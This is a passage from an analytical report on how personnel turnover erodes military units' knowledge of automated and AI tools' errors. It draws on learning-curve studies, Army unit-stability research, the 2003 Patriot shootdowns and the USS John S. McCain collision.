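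Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, argue that earlier research overstated forgetting because it left out other influences on productivity. They re-examined production of the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, around the time of strikes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had seen the MD-80 line firsthand while working on its costs as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*. Benkard had tested the effect of a 1977 strike at Lockheed and found it small and statistically insignificant, so the strike is unlikely to explain the whole rise in labor, though his result does not rule out other disruptions.

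To measure the effect of departures, researchers need to know who left and how much experience they had. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, worked this out for paramedics at Mississippi ambulance companies, using records of about 613,000 emergency runs for injuries between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance by the time from the alert to arrival at the hospital. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is nearby and free, so experienced crews did not get systematically easier cases.

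David and Brachet first treated each company's experience as a single stock and estimated that 70 percent of it survived each quarter, which leaves 24 percent after a year. They then separated the experience of people who had stayed, which kept 77 percent of its value each quarter, from that of people who had left, which kept 37 percent. They calculated that turnover caused about 62 percent of the forgetting and that individuals' fading skills caused the rest.

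They also showed how earlier researchers could have missed this. When they put only hiring and separation rates into the model and compared each area with itself over time, turnover seemed to have almost no effect. A company that loses its best paramedic has the same separation rate as one that loses a beginner. Argote and her colleagues also used such rates, so their result is weak evidence that departures did the shipyards no harm.

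Separation rates would be especially misleading for a military unit with fixed tours, because the person leaving is always the one who has been there longest. If one person in a unit of 24 completes a 24-month tour every month, only 4 percent of the people leave each month. But just before each departure, the members have served a total of 300 months in the unit, and the person leaving accounts for 24 of those, or 8 percent.

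| Study | Kept each month | Kept after a year | Finding on turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple: Liberty ships | 75–85% | 3–14% | No significant effect of hiring and separation rates |
| Thompson: Liberty ships | 94–97%, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly 100% | Tested through hiring and separation rates |
| Benkard: L-1011 aircraft | 96% | 61% | Suspected as a cause, but not measured |
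| David and Brachet: ambulance crews | 89% | 24% | Caused about 62% of the loss |

A staff could start with a working figure of 4 to 11 percent lost a month, the range between the aircraft and ambulance studies. The 8 percent from the imaginary unit falls inside it. The ambulance study is the better guide to the role of departures, but its monthly rate may be too high for knowledge of an AI tool's errors because David and Brachet measured speed, which they note fades faster than accuracy. The practical effect of experience was also modest, since paramedics with 50 percent more of it saved about 40 seconds on trips that averaged 36 minutes.

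Departures do less damage when an organization keeps some of its knowledge in procedures. *When does employee turnover matter?* (Hong, 2025) develops a theory of turnover in federal IT projects, which predicts that turnover has less effect when tasks are standardized and agencies are centralized. Liberty ships were highly standardized, which may be another reason why turnover had so little visible effect in the yards' records. Few units are likely to have written what they know about GenAI.mil into their procedures so soon.

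Benkard's study also gives a rough idea of how much knowledge a tool update might remove. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 in 1978, and Benkard estimated that experience with one version was worth about 70 percent as much on the other. If an AI tool's updates were equally disruptive, four in a year would reduce users' knowledge to about 24 percent of its starting level, even if nobody left the unit. A new fuselage is probably a bigger change than most software updates, so this is a pessimistic case.

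### When turnover helps

Newcomers can also improve what an organization knows, as the organization theorist James March showed with a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). In the simulation, an organization's 50 members hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, each of which has one of two values. A member can be right, wrong or without an opinion on each feature. The organization also has official beliefs, which March called its code. In each round, members replace some of their beliefs with the code's, and the code moves toward the majority view among the members who are right more often than it is.

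If nobody leaves, everyone eventually agrees with the code, and learning stops with some mistakes still in place. This happens too early when members adopt the code quickly, because the better-informed ones give up correct beliefs before those beliefs enter the code. March then had some members leave at random each round and replaced them with people whose beliefs were random. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. When members adopted the code quickly, moderate turnover still made it more accurate, because the newcomers disagreed with it and were sometimes right. With too much turnover, people left before their knowledge could enter the code.

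The benefit depends on newcomers having a fair chance of being right. In the simulation, that chance is about one in three for any feature because there are only three possible beliefs. Hardly anyone joins a unit already believing, by luck, that its detector confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers. A newcomer might know this from using the same detector in another unit, but March's simulation assigns newcomers' beliefs at random.

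March's code also learns from the members who are right most often. A real unit would have to work out who they are, and results are a poor guide when errors are rare. Suppose two officers each use a tool 100 times, and only one of them knows about an error that occurs once in 200 uses. There is a 61 percent chance that the error will not come up in a given set of 100 uses, in which case knowing about it makes no difference to the officer's record. For rare errors, then, turnover replaces people who know something with people who almost certainly do not.

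Turnover is more useful against warnings that have gone out of date. March also ran the simulation with a world that kept changing, and without newcomers the code grew less and less accurate, because nobody was left to disagree with it. A staff could get stuck in the same way if it had a rule to switch off its detector in the rain and the developers then repaired the fault. As long as everyone follows the rule, nobody finds out that the detector now works in the rain. A newcomer who has not heard of the rule may leave the detector on and discover the repair, but the same newcomer would also have left it on before the repair, when it was still missing vehicles.

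## What turnover does to the performance of military units

Factory and ambulance records can show how fast an organization loses know-how. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared turnover in US Army units with the units' scores in gunnery tests and mock battles to find out whether that loss makes a unit worse at its job. Their results disagree, and they studied tank crews and infantry, not people using AI tools.

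### How many of the people who deploy are new

*Reserve Component Unit Instability* (Lippiatt and Polich, 2010) uses monthly personnel records to follow Army reserve units through 153 deployments between 2003 and 2008. Of the soldiers who deployed, 40 to 50 percent had been in their unit for less than a year. Turnover was highest among officers, whom the Army tended to transfer from one deploying unit to another. If a detector had failed in a revealing way more than a year before such a deployment, nearly half of the soldiers who deployed would not have been in the unit to see it.

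The newcomers had also missed training. Some units had taught important subjects, such as urban warfare and dealing with improvised bombs, so early that 30 to 50 percent of those who deployed would have missed them. The Army then trained the newcomers, and no unit arrived late. *Leadership Stability in Army Reserve Component Units* (Lippiatt and Polich, 2013), a later study for the same research institute, RAND, found similar turnover among unit leaders. Full-time units show the same patterns but can recover faster because their members are available to train every day.

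These figures measure turnover and punctuality, not how well the units performed. The Army could repeat the missed lessons because they were on a training schedule. A departed analyst's knowledge of a detector probably isn't on any schedule, so nobody would notice that the newcomers had missed it.

### Tank crews who had just met

Newell Eaton and Janet Neff of the Army Research Institute, which studies soldiers' behavior and training, deliberately created turnover in tank crews and measured the result (*The Effects of Tank Crew Turbulence on Tank Gunnery Performance*, 1978). They first surveyed 211 crews in Germany and compared the answers with scores on Table VIII, the firing course on which tank crews qualify. Full crews had typically been together for only one or two months, and the length of that time made no measurable difference to their scores. Crews opened fire sooner if the commander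 had more experience in the job or had trained longer with the gunner, and they hit more targets if the gunner had trained longer. These effects were small.

In an experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, 40 tank crews fired a course in four groups of 9 to 11 crews each. Some crews stayed intact, while others were made up of men who did their usual jobs with new crewmates in a different tank. These mixed crews shot as well as the intact ones.

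Crews did much worse when the men also moved up a job, with gunners acting as commanders and loaders as gunners. They averaged 786 points, compared with 1,236 for another group, and the difference was clearest at night. In the remaining crews, experienced commanders and drivers worked with gunners and loaders who came from outside the tank force, including cooks and military policemen, and had three days of training. These crews did about as well as the intact ones.

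Performance, then, suffered little when men worked with strangers but a lot when they worked in an unfamiliar job. The men with new crewmates kept all their own knowledge, like a Maven analyst who moves to another headquarters with the same software. The men who moved up were more like a staff officer who inherits a colleague's workstation. Their battalion had taught them about the new job in a classroom but had found no time for hands-on practice.

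The success of the cooks and policemen suggests that a short course can sometimes replace months of experience. But their instructors knew what the test would involve and left out everything else, including tactics and normal maintenance. A unit could design an equally efficient course on a tool's errors only if it already had a good list of those errors.

Eaton and Neff's experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of working with strangers. Even the intact crews had little experience together, so the experiment compared crews whose members had known each other briefly with crews whose members had just met. The scores were also unreliable. When the 11 intact crews fired the course a second time, their total points had a correlation of only 0.43 with their first results. The links that Eaton and Neff had found in Germany did not reappear among the Fort Carson crews.

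### Mock battles in the desert

At the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, Army units fight mock battles against a trained opposing force while observers rate their performance. O'Mara (1989), in *Relationship of Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance*, surveyed 31 platoons from one brigade shortly before they went there, as part of research in 1987 and 1988. Platoons whose members had served longer in their company, the next larger unit, earned better ratings. The link was strongest for squad leaders. Time in the platoon itself had no significant relationship with performance, although almost 22 percent of the ordinary soldiers had joined just for the exercise.

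O'Mara suggested that moving people between platoons does less harm than bringing in outsiders. If the same is true of staffs, a headquarters loses less when its Maven operator takes another job there than when the operator leaves the base. But the better platoons also had more senior squad leaders, so long service in the Army may explain part of the result. Platoons whose leaders had more experience of the training center did not do measurably better, which would be surprising if experience mattered so much. O'Mara described the analysis as preliminary, and one brigade is too narrow a sample to be conclusive.

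Later data from the same research program covered seven brigades. In *Relationships Among CCF Performance, Optempo, and Mission Performance*, written in 1994, Keesling and Ford (2002) counted how many of up to 12 mock battles each brigade's two task forces had won. The totals ranged from zero to five. They measured stability as the share of people who had been in their companies for at least four months before the exercise. Its correlation with success was 0.63 for officers, 0.12 for sergeants and −0.45 for other enlisted soldiers.

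Stable enlisted ranks therefore seemed to be associated with defeat. However, three of the seven brigades included battalions from COHORT, a program that kept recruits together in one company for three years. Those battalions had very stable enlisted ranks but tended to do less field training. Keesling and Ford thought the battalions' commanders might have overestimated the benefits of stability and trained their units less as a result.

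The number of miles that a brigade's combat vehicles had driven in the previous six months was a rough measure of field training. Together with officer stability, it gave this equation:

$$\text{battles won} = -15.07 + 0.0062 \times \text{miles per vehicle} + 0.164 \times \text{officer stability in percent}$$

By this estimate, keeping another 10 percent of officers in place adds 1.6 victories, about as many as driving each vehicle another 266 miles. The equation accounts for 91 percent of the variation between brigades, but a fit that close could easily arise by chance, because Keesling and Ford chose officer stability from 22 candidate measures to help fit only seven results. With seven brigades, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none of the three correlations for stability did. The Army Research Institute published the analysis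 with a warning that it might not meet the institute's scientific standards.

In *Light Infantry Performance at the Combat Training Centers*, Dyer, Fober and colleagues (1992) similarly found that platoons earned higher ratings when their leaders had more experience and had served together longer. The finding is tentative because the researchers had complete data for only two of the six battalions, and unexpected deployments ended the research before they could add more.

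The pattern seems to disappear among battalion command groups. In a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, *The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance*, Peterson (2008) tested whether battalions with stable command groups were more proficient at the National Training Center. Peterson found no strong or widespread relationship, and concluded that the Army might have more freedom to move officers than its new personnel policy allowed.

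These results may differ because turnover does more damage among people who do a task directly than among those who oversee it. That would fit what O'Mara found about squad leaders. If so, a headquarters should worry more about losing the people who use its AI tools every day than about losing its commander. But the studies also measured stability in different ways, which may be why they disagree.

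### The argument over keeping units together

The policy that Peterson questioned dates from 2003, when the Army began reorganizing its combat brigades so that soldiers would stay together for about three years. Pat Towell examined the case for it in *Forging the Sword* (2004), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a research institute in Washington. According to Towell, the Army's main argument was cohesion, because soldiers who know and trust one another should cope better with the stress of battle.

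Its other argument was that a stable unit would not have to keep repeating basic lessons for newcomers. Army units in the continental United States were replacing an average of 15 percent of their people every quarter. One officer complained that few units could progress from one exercise to the next because 5 or 10 percent of their people had changed in between, and as many as a third over a summer.

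The argument about learning is more relevant to AI tools. Towell quotes *Military Readiness*, a 1999 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office blamed turnover, personnel shortages and a high pace of operations for units arriving at the training centers badly prepared. Units also struggled to use what they learned there. They went home with detailed recommendations from the observers, but many of the officers and sergeants who had taken part then moved to other posts, and their successors had the written advice but not the experience that prompted it.

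Towell nevertheless found the link between stability and effectiveness "less clear than often asserted". Supporters of stable units often argued that the German army fought better in the Second World War because it kept its men together. Newer historical research suggests that its replacement system had largely broken down by 1944, and that ideology and harsh punishment did much to keep its soldiers fighting. American infantry divisions steadily took in replacements who were strangers to the men already there, yet remained effective. Of the 42 that fought in Europe, 18 suffered more casualties in 1944 and 1945 than they had men at any one time.

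In Vietnam, most soldiers served individual one-year tours. Towell points out that units performed well under this policy in the early years of the war. Failures of leadership and the loss of public support better explain the Army's later collapse in discipline than the constant turnover that critics blamed. Individual tours also reduced psychiatric casualties. Psychiatric cases made up 6 percent of medical evacuations in 1968, compared with about 23 percent in the Second World War, although less continuous fighting probably also lowered the share.

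COHORT should have provided better evidence. Army medical researchers conducted 37,000 survey interviews and found that soldiers in COHORT units felt closer to their comrades than other soldiers did. But the researchers did not collect data on whether stable units became better at teamwork. The Army's training command gathered results from group exercises but did not score them in a way that allowed comparison.

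Commanders in one COHORT division, the 7th Infantry, reported that their stable units overtook ordinary ones within 60 to 90 days. By the second year, the division had so many other duties that its units trained too little and began to lose their skills. Its officers had also continued to rotate. Towell concluded that stability helps only if a unit has good leaders and increasingly demanding training, and that a well-led unit can absorb some turnover. Towell still thought the Army's plan was worth trying because so many experienced commanders believed that turnover did harm.

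Much of this skeptical case is persuasive about cohesion, but less so about knowledge. A division may have remained effective even though turnover harmed it, just as an aircraft carrier with a constantly changing crew can operate safely even if its newcomers know less than the people they replaced. Towell's own evidence from Vietnam suggests that turnover did substantial harm. Officers usually commanded combat units there for no more than six months, and many company commanders said that they had become competent only in the last month or two. In sizable firefights, battalions whose commanders had served longer than six months suffered casualties at two-thirds the rate of the others. The commanders who stayed may have been better to begin with, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

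Keeping units together helps soldiers trust one another, but it could worsen the loss of local knowledge because it reduces turnover for three years, then concentrates it at the end. General Matthew Ridgway, the American commander in Korea from 1951, opposed replacing whole units there partly because new troops would lose the chance to learn from soldiers who already knew the enemy and the terrain. The same objection applies to a detector that fails in one valley, because everyone who could warn the newcomers would leave together, as in a relief in place.

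### What a score leaves out

Gunnery scores measure skills that a crew uses all the time, but knowing about a rare error affects a score only if the error comes up. The Fort Carson course had 20 engagements, so if the crews had used an AI aiming aid that was wrong once in 200 engagements, only about one crew in ten would have encountered the error.

It would take an enormous experiment to detect the loss of such knowledge from scores alone. Suppose that a crew can earn 100 points, that each engagement counts equally, and that crews who do not know about the error lose every engagement in which it occurs. Crews who know about it lose none of them for that reason. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ points between the two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need roughly this many crews in each:

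$$n = \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from crew to crew. If it is 20 points, the numbers are:

| How often the tool is wrong | Average points lost by crews who do not know | Crews needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 10 uses | 10 | 64 |
| Once in 50 uses | 2 | 1,600 |
| Once in 200 uses | 0.5 | 25,600 |

Eaton and Neff had about ten crews in each group. Real exercises involve many more decisions than a firing course, so a staff might see a rare error several times in two weeks. But observers who judge only whether a brigade won would struggle to trace a defeat to one bad output.

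The timing of exercises also hides some of the loss. According to Towell, the Army typically postponed key people's transfers until after their unit had been to a training center. The observers therefore rated many units when their leadership was unusually stable. This would make any effect of turnover harder to see, perhaps including the one that Peterson looked for. Location matters too, because a test in the California desert does not measure what a unit knows about how its detector behaves in a European forest.

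Researchers could avoid most of these problems by planting errors. They could give every staff the same AI outputs, including some that fit a known failure pattern, and count how many of those each staff caught. A few dozen staffs would be enough to reveal a large difference. Repeating the test after a rotation, with new examples of the same pattern, would show how much of the knowledge had left with the people.

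### Direct evidence

No published study, military or civilian, appears to have tracked what happens to users' knowledge of an AI tool's errors when personnel change. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines the reverse case, in which the users stay and developers update the tool. It describes a user's knowledge as a function that sorts every input into those the user trusts the AI to handle correctly and those the user does not. Researchers could use this description to study turnover by asking departing and arriving users to sort the same inputs, then comparing both sets of answers with the tool's actual errors.

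The closest evidence about turnover comes from ordinary software development. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports interviews with ten people at a national space research center, six of whom said their teams lost knowledge of past failures because developers came and went so often. One had joined shortly before a senior colleague left, and recalled that "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds". Another had saved a lot of time by reading teammates' notes on earlier problems. These are personal impressions from one organization, and a software fault is often easier to reproduce than a language model's mistake, but the developers described much the same loss that a military staff would face.

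## Patriot crews and the USS John S. McCain: automation whose faults were known to some

In two military accidents, some people knew how an automated system could go wrong, but the people operating it did not. In Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died. Both automated systems followed rules written by engineers rather than patterns learned from data. Some of the people at the controls were inexperienced, but longer tours might not have taught them what they needed to know, because much of it had never reached their units.

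### How the Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, describes the history of automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

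An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army would have tolerated some mistakes. Patriot had to work at much lower altitudes, in airspace full of objects harder to identify. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that the automatic mode was too *brittle* to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance to units not to use that mode.

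The Army later had a good reason to change its mind. From 1988 it upgraded Patriot to stop short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to work through every step of an engagement. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and seemed to succeed. Hawley heard anecdotal reports that they had come close to firing on friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident and began to rely on the mode too much. Congressional and independent analysts later concluded that Patriot might have missed every Scud it targeted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. If they were right, the Army had come to trust the system because it misread the results.

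Using the automatic mode only against missiles did not make aircraft safe, because the computer classified the targets. A crew could follow such a rule exactly and still shoot down a fighter that the computer had misclassified as a missile.

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defense. He also urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with the automatic mode, but did not persuade them. After the Gulf War, he writes, the Army staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced people and gave them less training.

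### The shootdowns of 2003

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements of supposed ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The ratio of wrong to correct engagements was therefore two to nine, or 0.22, well below Stringham and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5, but the two errors killed three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, and the crew acted on a false classification of it. By Hawley's account, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. CBS-11, a Texas television station, reported instead that both aircraft had appeared on the screens as ballistic missiles.

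Some soldiers probably knew by then that a missile shown on the screen might not be real. CBS-11 reported that the war produced hundreds of false missile tracks, and its news team in Kuwait had noticed problems with one unit's batteries in the weeks before the invasion. But according to Hawley, the Army's position was that crews should trust the system without question.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check a target before Patriot fired, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

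Then the system reported another ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was coordinating several batteries from a battalion command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its seeker detected a Navy F-18.

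Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. Rotation cannot explain this mistake, because the standby arrangement was less than two weeks old. The invasion began on 20 March, and FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* dates the shootdown to 2 April.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. If he is right, crews with longer service but the same training might have fired too. More experience would probably have helped most in the F-18 shootdown, since a director who had often practiced with launchers on standby might have remembered what "ready" meant.

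In 2004, Hawley gave his old paper to the senior officer who had led the inquiry. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer who had been one of the inquiry's main technical specialists. The warrant officer asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992, and said that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF [Operation Iraqi Freedom]".

The Army still had this knowledge. Hawley was still working there and the warning was in writing, but the Army had not acted on it. Rotation may have made inaction easier, because few of the officers who discussed the danger with him in 1992 are likely to have held the same jobs in 2003. But some of those officers had rejected the warning when they first heard it.

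Nearly all of this account comes from Hawley, who had an interest in showing that the Army should have listened. His laboratory did not publish a version of the paper until 2005, after the shootdowns, so outsiders cannot easily check what the 1992 text predicted. Hawley also acknowledges that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make with automation but poor at predicting when or how often. Such a warning is therefore easy to dismiss when ten years pass without incident.

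### Whether Patriot crews still move on too soon

After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley judged in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews did not stay in hands-on jobs long enough to become truly proficient. He blamed the Army's routine personnel practices. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

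His judgment deserves weight because he had watched Patriot crews for decades, but it is one expert's opinion. He gives no figures for how long crew members held their positions and does not compare experienced crews with new ones. He also had several complaints about the crews' training, including its emphasis on memorized drills, which keeping people in place longer would not have fixed.

Public reporting from 2026 does not settle whether the problem remains. The Army planned to merge the jobs of running Patriot's fire-control station and running its launchers into one specialty, starting on 1 October. It hoped to recruit about 300 soldiers for the new specialty before then, according to Terrill's *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) warns that crews in constant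 combat operations in the Middle East may have no time for the extra training. A soldier who divides time equally between the two jobs will need twice as many months to gain the same experience at the fire-control screen.

The fighting may have given crews more experience with the system's behavior than years of exercises would, which would make the next handover more important. Small Wars Journal predicts that newly cross-trained crews will start replacing those in the Middle East, and the departing crews will be the ones who have seen how Patriot behaves there. None of these reports covers how long crew members had been in their jobs.

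### The steering system on the McCain

In 2016, technicians replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which put most of the controls on touch screens. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, report that the crew soon came to distrust it. By March 2017, the ship's engineers were calling it "unstable". In August alone it issued 63 alerts, most of them about steering. Most of the problems were quickly fixed, usually with a reboot. The Navy had waived a requirement that the ship carry a technician specially trained to maintain the system.

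Sailors could steer the ship from several stations. One sailor at the *helm* normally controlled both the rudder and the speed. Another at the *lee helm*, next to it on the bridge, could take over the speed. A third station, aft steering, was at the rear of the ship. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to act to transfer control of the rudder from one to the other. In the backup manual mode, any station could take control by itself. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could take over at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

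The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often used the backup mode. When National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators asked him why, he said that it connected the controls more directly to the steering and that "we were more comfortable in that configuration", according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). He did not cite the earlier faults, but Miller and colleagues conclude that months of false alarms had destroyed his trust in the system. They also report another false alarm just before he ordered the change on the night of the accident.

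Sanchez told investigators that he had discussed the system with two other captains in Japan, and that all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. Written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal mode, but crews on the McCain and similar ships commonly used the backup mode. The captains had shared this workaround, but apparently not the fact that it removed a safeguard. Miller and colleagues found that this danger was not clear even to the Navy.

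### Who was on the bridge

Three of the people on watch had come on temporary duty from the USS Antietam, a cruiser with different steering controls. They were the lee helmsman, the boatswain's mate who supervised the sailors at the controls, and a junior officer. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) says they were there to gain time at sea while the Antietam was under repair. Miller and colleagues say that the boatswain's mate and the lee helmsman were filling gaps in the McCain's crew, and both reasons may be true.

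The ship's records listed the boatswain's mate and the junior officer as qualified from the day they arrived, and the lee helmsman qualified within a few weeks. But *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of the official findings, reports that the McCain's qualification standard did not require anyone to demonstrate how to move steering or speed control between stations. By the time of the accident, the boatswain's mate had been aboard for three months, long enough to look experienced without having practiced that transfer.

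The ship's permanent crew was not much better prepared. The helmsman had joined the Navy in February and had steered the ship alone only six times before. He could remember splitting the controls only once or twice. The chief petty officer responsible for training these sailors had received at most an hour of instruction on the system.

### Three minutes and 19 seconds

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the McCain was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. At about 5:19 a.m., Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed. He ordered the lee helmsman to take over the speed. While carrying out the order, someone accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The times below come from the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

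| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5:20:39 | The lee helm took control of steering, and the rudder moved to the center |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reported that he had lost steering |
| 5:22:07 | The lee helmsman slowed the left propeller but not the right |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering took control of the rudder |
| 5:23:16 | The helm took it back |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matched the speeds of the two propellers |
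| 5:23:27 | Aft steering took control again |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker Alnic MC struck the left side of the ship |

The steering worked throughout. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against a current, so the ship began drifting left when the rudder centered. Transferring the speed controls had also unlinked the controls of the two propellers. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the right propeller kept its old speed for more than a minute, which made the ship turn left faster. A brief left rudder order from aft steering made the turn worse. The collision killed ten sailors, who were in sleeping quarters below the waterline, and injured 48.

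The crew could have recovered control by pressing the emergency override button at the helm. The NTSB found that this would probably have prevented the collision, according to the boating magazine PassageMaker. But the helmsman thought the button would send steering to the rear of the ship, a mistake that Miller and colleagues found was widespread among the crew. The officer in charge of the watch also told the helmsman to skip that step of the emergency procedure. According to Soule, the officer believed the ship was already in backup manual mode. The ship had been in that mode until the lee helm took control in computer-assisted mode.

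The officer knew about the captain's workaround, and knowing the usual setting led her to skip the step that would probably have saved the ship. A newcomer who had never heard of the backup mode might have followed the procedure as written.

### How much of this was rotation

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures, and lists the backup mode as a contributing factor. Fatigue probably contributed too, since the 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

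Temporary assignments also contributed. The U.S. Navy found that sailors from the Antietam were not trained well enough to make up for the differences between the ships' controls. Like the tank crewmen at Fort Carson who did badly after moving up a job, they had too little practice in what their new positions required. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* calls the problem "configuration variance" and compares it to switching between versions of Windows. A sailor qualified on one version of the controls may not be able to operate another safely.

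But if the Antietam sailors had not been aboard, whoever took their place might have made the same mistakes. Many of the McCain's own sailors did not understand the override button, and the most senior officer responsible for training standards did not know how to transfer steering between stations, so the newcomers could not have learned the procedure from the people around them. The Navy's manual also left out part of the procedure for splitting the controls in backup mode and did not mention the on-screen box that kept the propellers working together, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*.

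Rotation therefore made a badly prepared ship more dangerous, but it did not remove knowledge the crew had once had. Keeping every sailor in place for another year would have prevented the accident only if the crew had also learned and practiced the missing procedures.

### When a workaround becomes a trap

People usually adopt a workaround because they have noticed a fault, so it is a use of reliance knowledge. It becomes dangerous when it changes the meaning of an order, a control or a display for someone who does not know about the change. In another example from the destroyers' navigation system, Miller and colleagues report that the Navy discovered in 2014 that one component malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships at once. The Navy told sailors to delete some before the total got that high, which kept the system running but left the screen incomplete.

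| System | Reason for the workaround | Workaround | What could mislead someone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | The computer had misclassified a friendly aircraft | Keep launchers on standby | "Ready" sounds like preparation but allows the system to fire |
| McCain steering | The captain was more comfortable with the backup mode | Steer in backup mode | One sailor can take the steering without another's consent |
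| Navy ship tracking | A component failed above 150 ships | Delete tracked ships | The screen looks complete but omits ships |

If a handover note contains only the instruction "Use backup mode in traffic", the successor learns the workaround but not its danger. They also need to know what fault it is meant to avoid, what it changes, and when to stop using it. The same applies to AI tools. Suppose a staff raises a detector's threshold because it keeps marking tractors as military trucks. This stops the false alarms, but the detector also misses some real military trucks. A new analyst who does not know about the change may see no detections and conclude that no trucks are there.

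After the collision, the Navy sent every destroyer instructions about the risk of accidentally transferring control, rather than relying on each crew to remember it. It later required captains to certify that their crews knew how to transfer control properly. The Navy also required captains to assign steering and speed to different sailors, as Sanchez had tried to do. The NTSB wanted ships to use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. The Navy also planned to install physical throttles, which should leave newcomers with less to learn about the touch screens.

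### What rule-based automation shows about language models

Either hazard could have been described in one sentence, such as "In automatic mode, a ready launcher will fire." That is far easier to write down than an officer's sense that a paragraph in a model's summary is wrong. Yet the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or did not think of it in time, and the sailors on the McCain had no clear instructions. If military organizations can fail to pass on such simple facts, they will probably do no better with vaguer knowledge about language models. This lesson carries over best from the two cases because it concerns organizations more than software.

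The errors themselves carry over less well to language models. Hawley describes Patriot's algorithms as brittle because they apply black-and-white rules to a world that contains gray areas. A language model can respond flexibly to an ambiguous request, but its answer may be fluent and wrong. A staff that studies how Patriot misclassified aircraft will not learn which regulations a model is likely to invent.

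An engineer could also have worked out what a ready launcher or a steering button would do by reading the design or trying it once. Nobody can work out all the ways a language model fails by these methods, and a single trial reveals little when the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, as Hägele and colleagues found. A better manual might have prevented the McCain's collision, but a manual for a language model can cover only the failure patterns that someone has already noticed, so a unit depends more on its experienced users.

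Staffs using language models often have more time than the Patriot crews and the McCain's sailors had. An officer who receives a draft order can look up a regulation before signing it. A Maven operator checking a possible target under time pressure is closer to the position of a Patriot crew. Hawley warns that long periods without trouble lead operators to stop making checks, which could happen to the officer or the Maven operator.

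Users develop workarounds for language models too. An officer who has caught a GenAI.mil agent inventing paragraph numbers might add a standing instruction never to cite them. A successor with access to the agent's settings can read the instruction but, if it gives no reason, may mistake it for a style preference and delete it.

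## Handover from one person or unit to the next

An officer who has told an AI agent never to cite paragraph numbers can explain why in a minute, if the successor arrives before the officer leaves. Armed forces had handover procedures, both for single posts and for whole units, long before they had AI tools. These handovers are a departing user's best chance to pass on what they know about a tool.

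### Two weeks together, if the dates match

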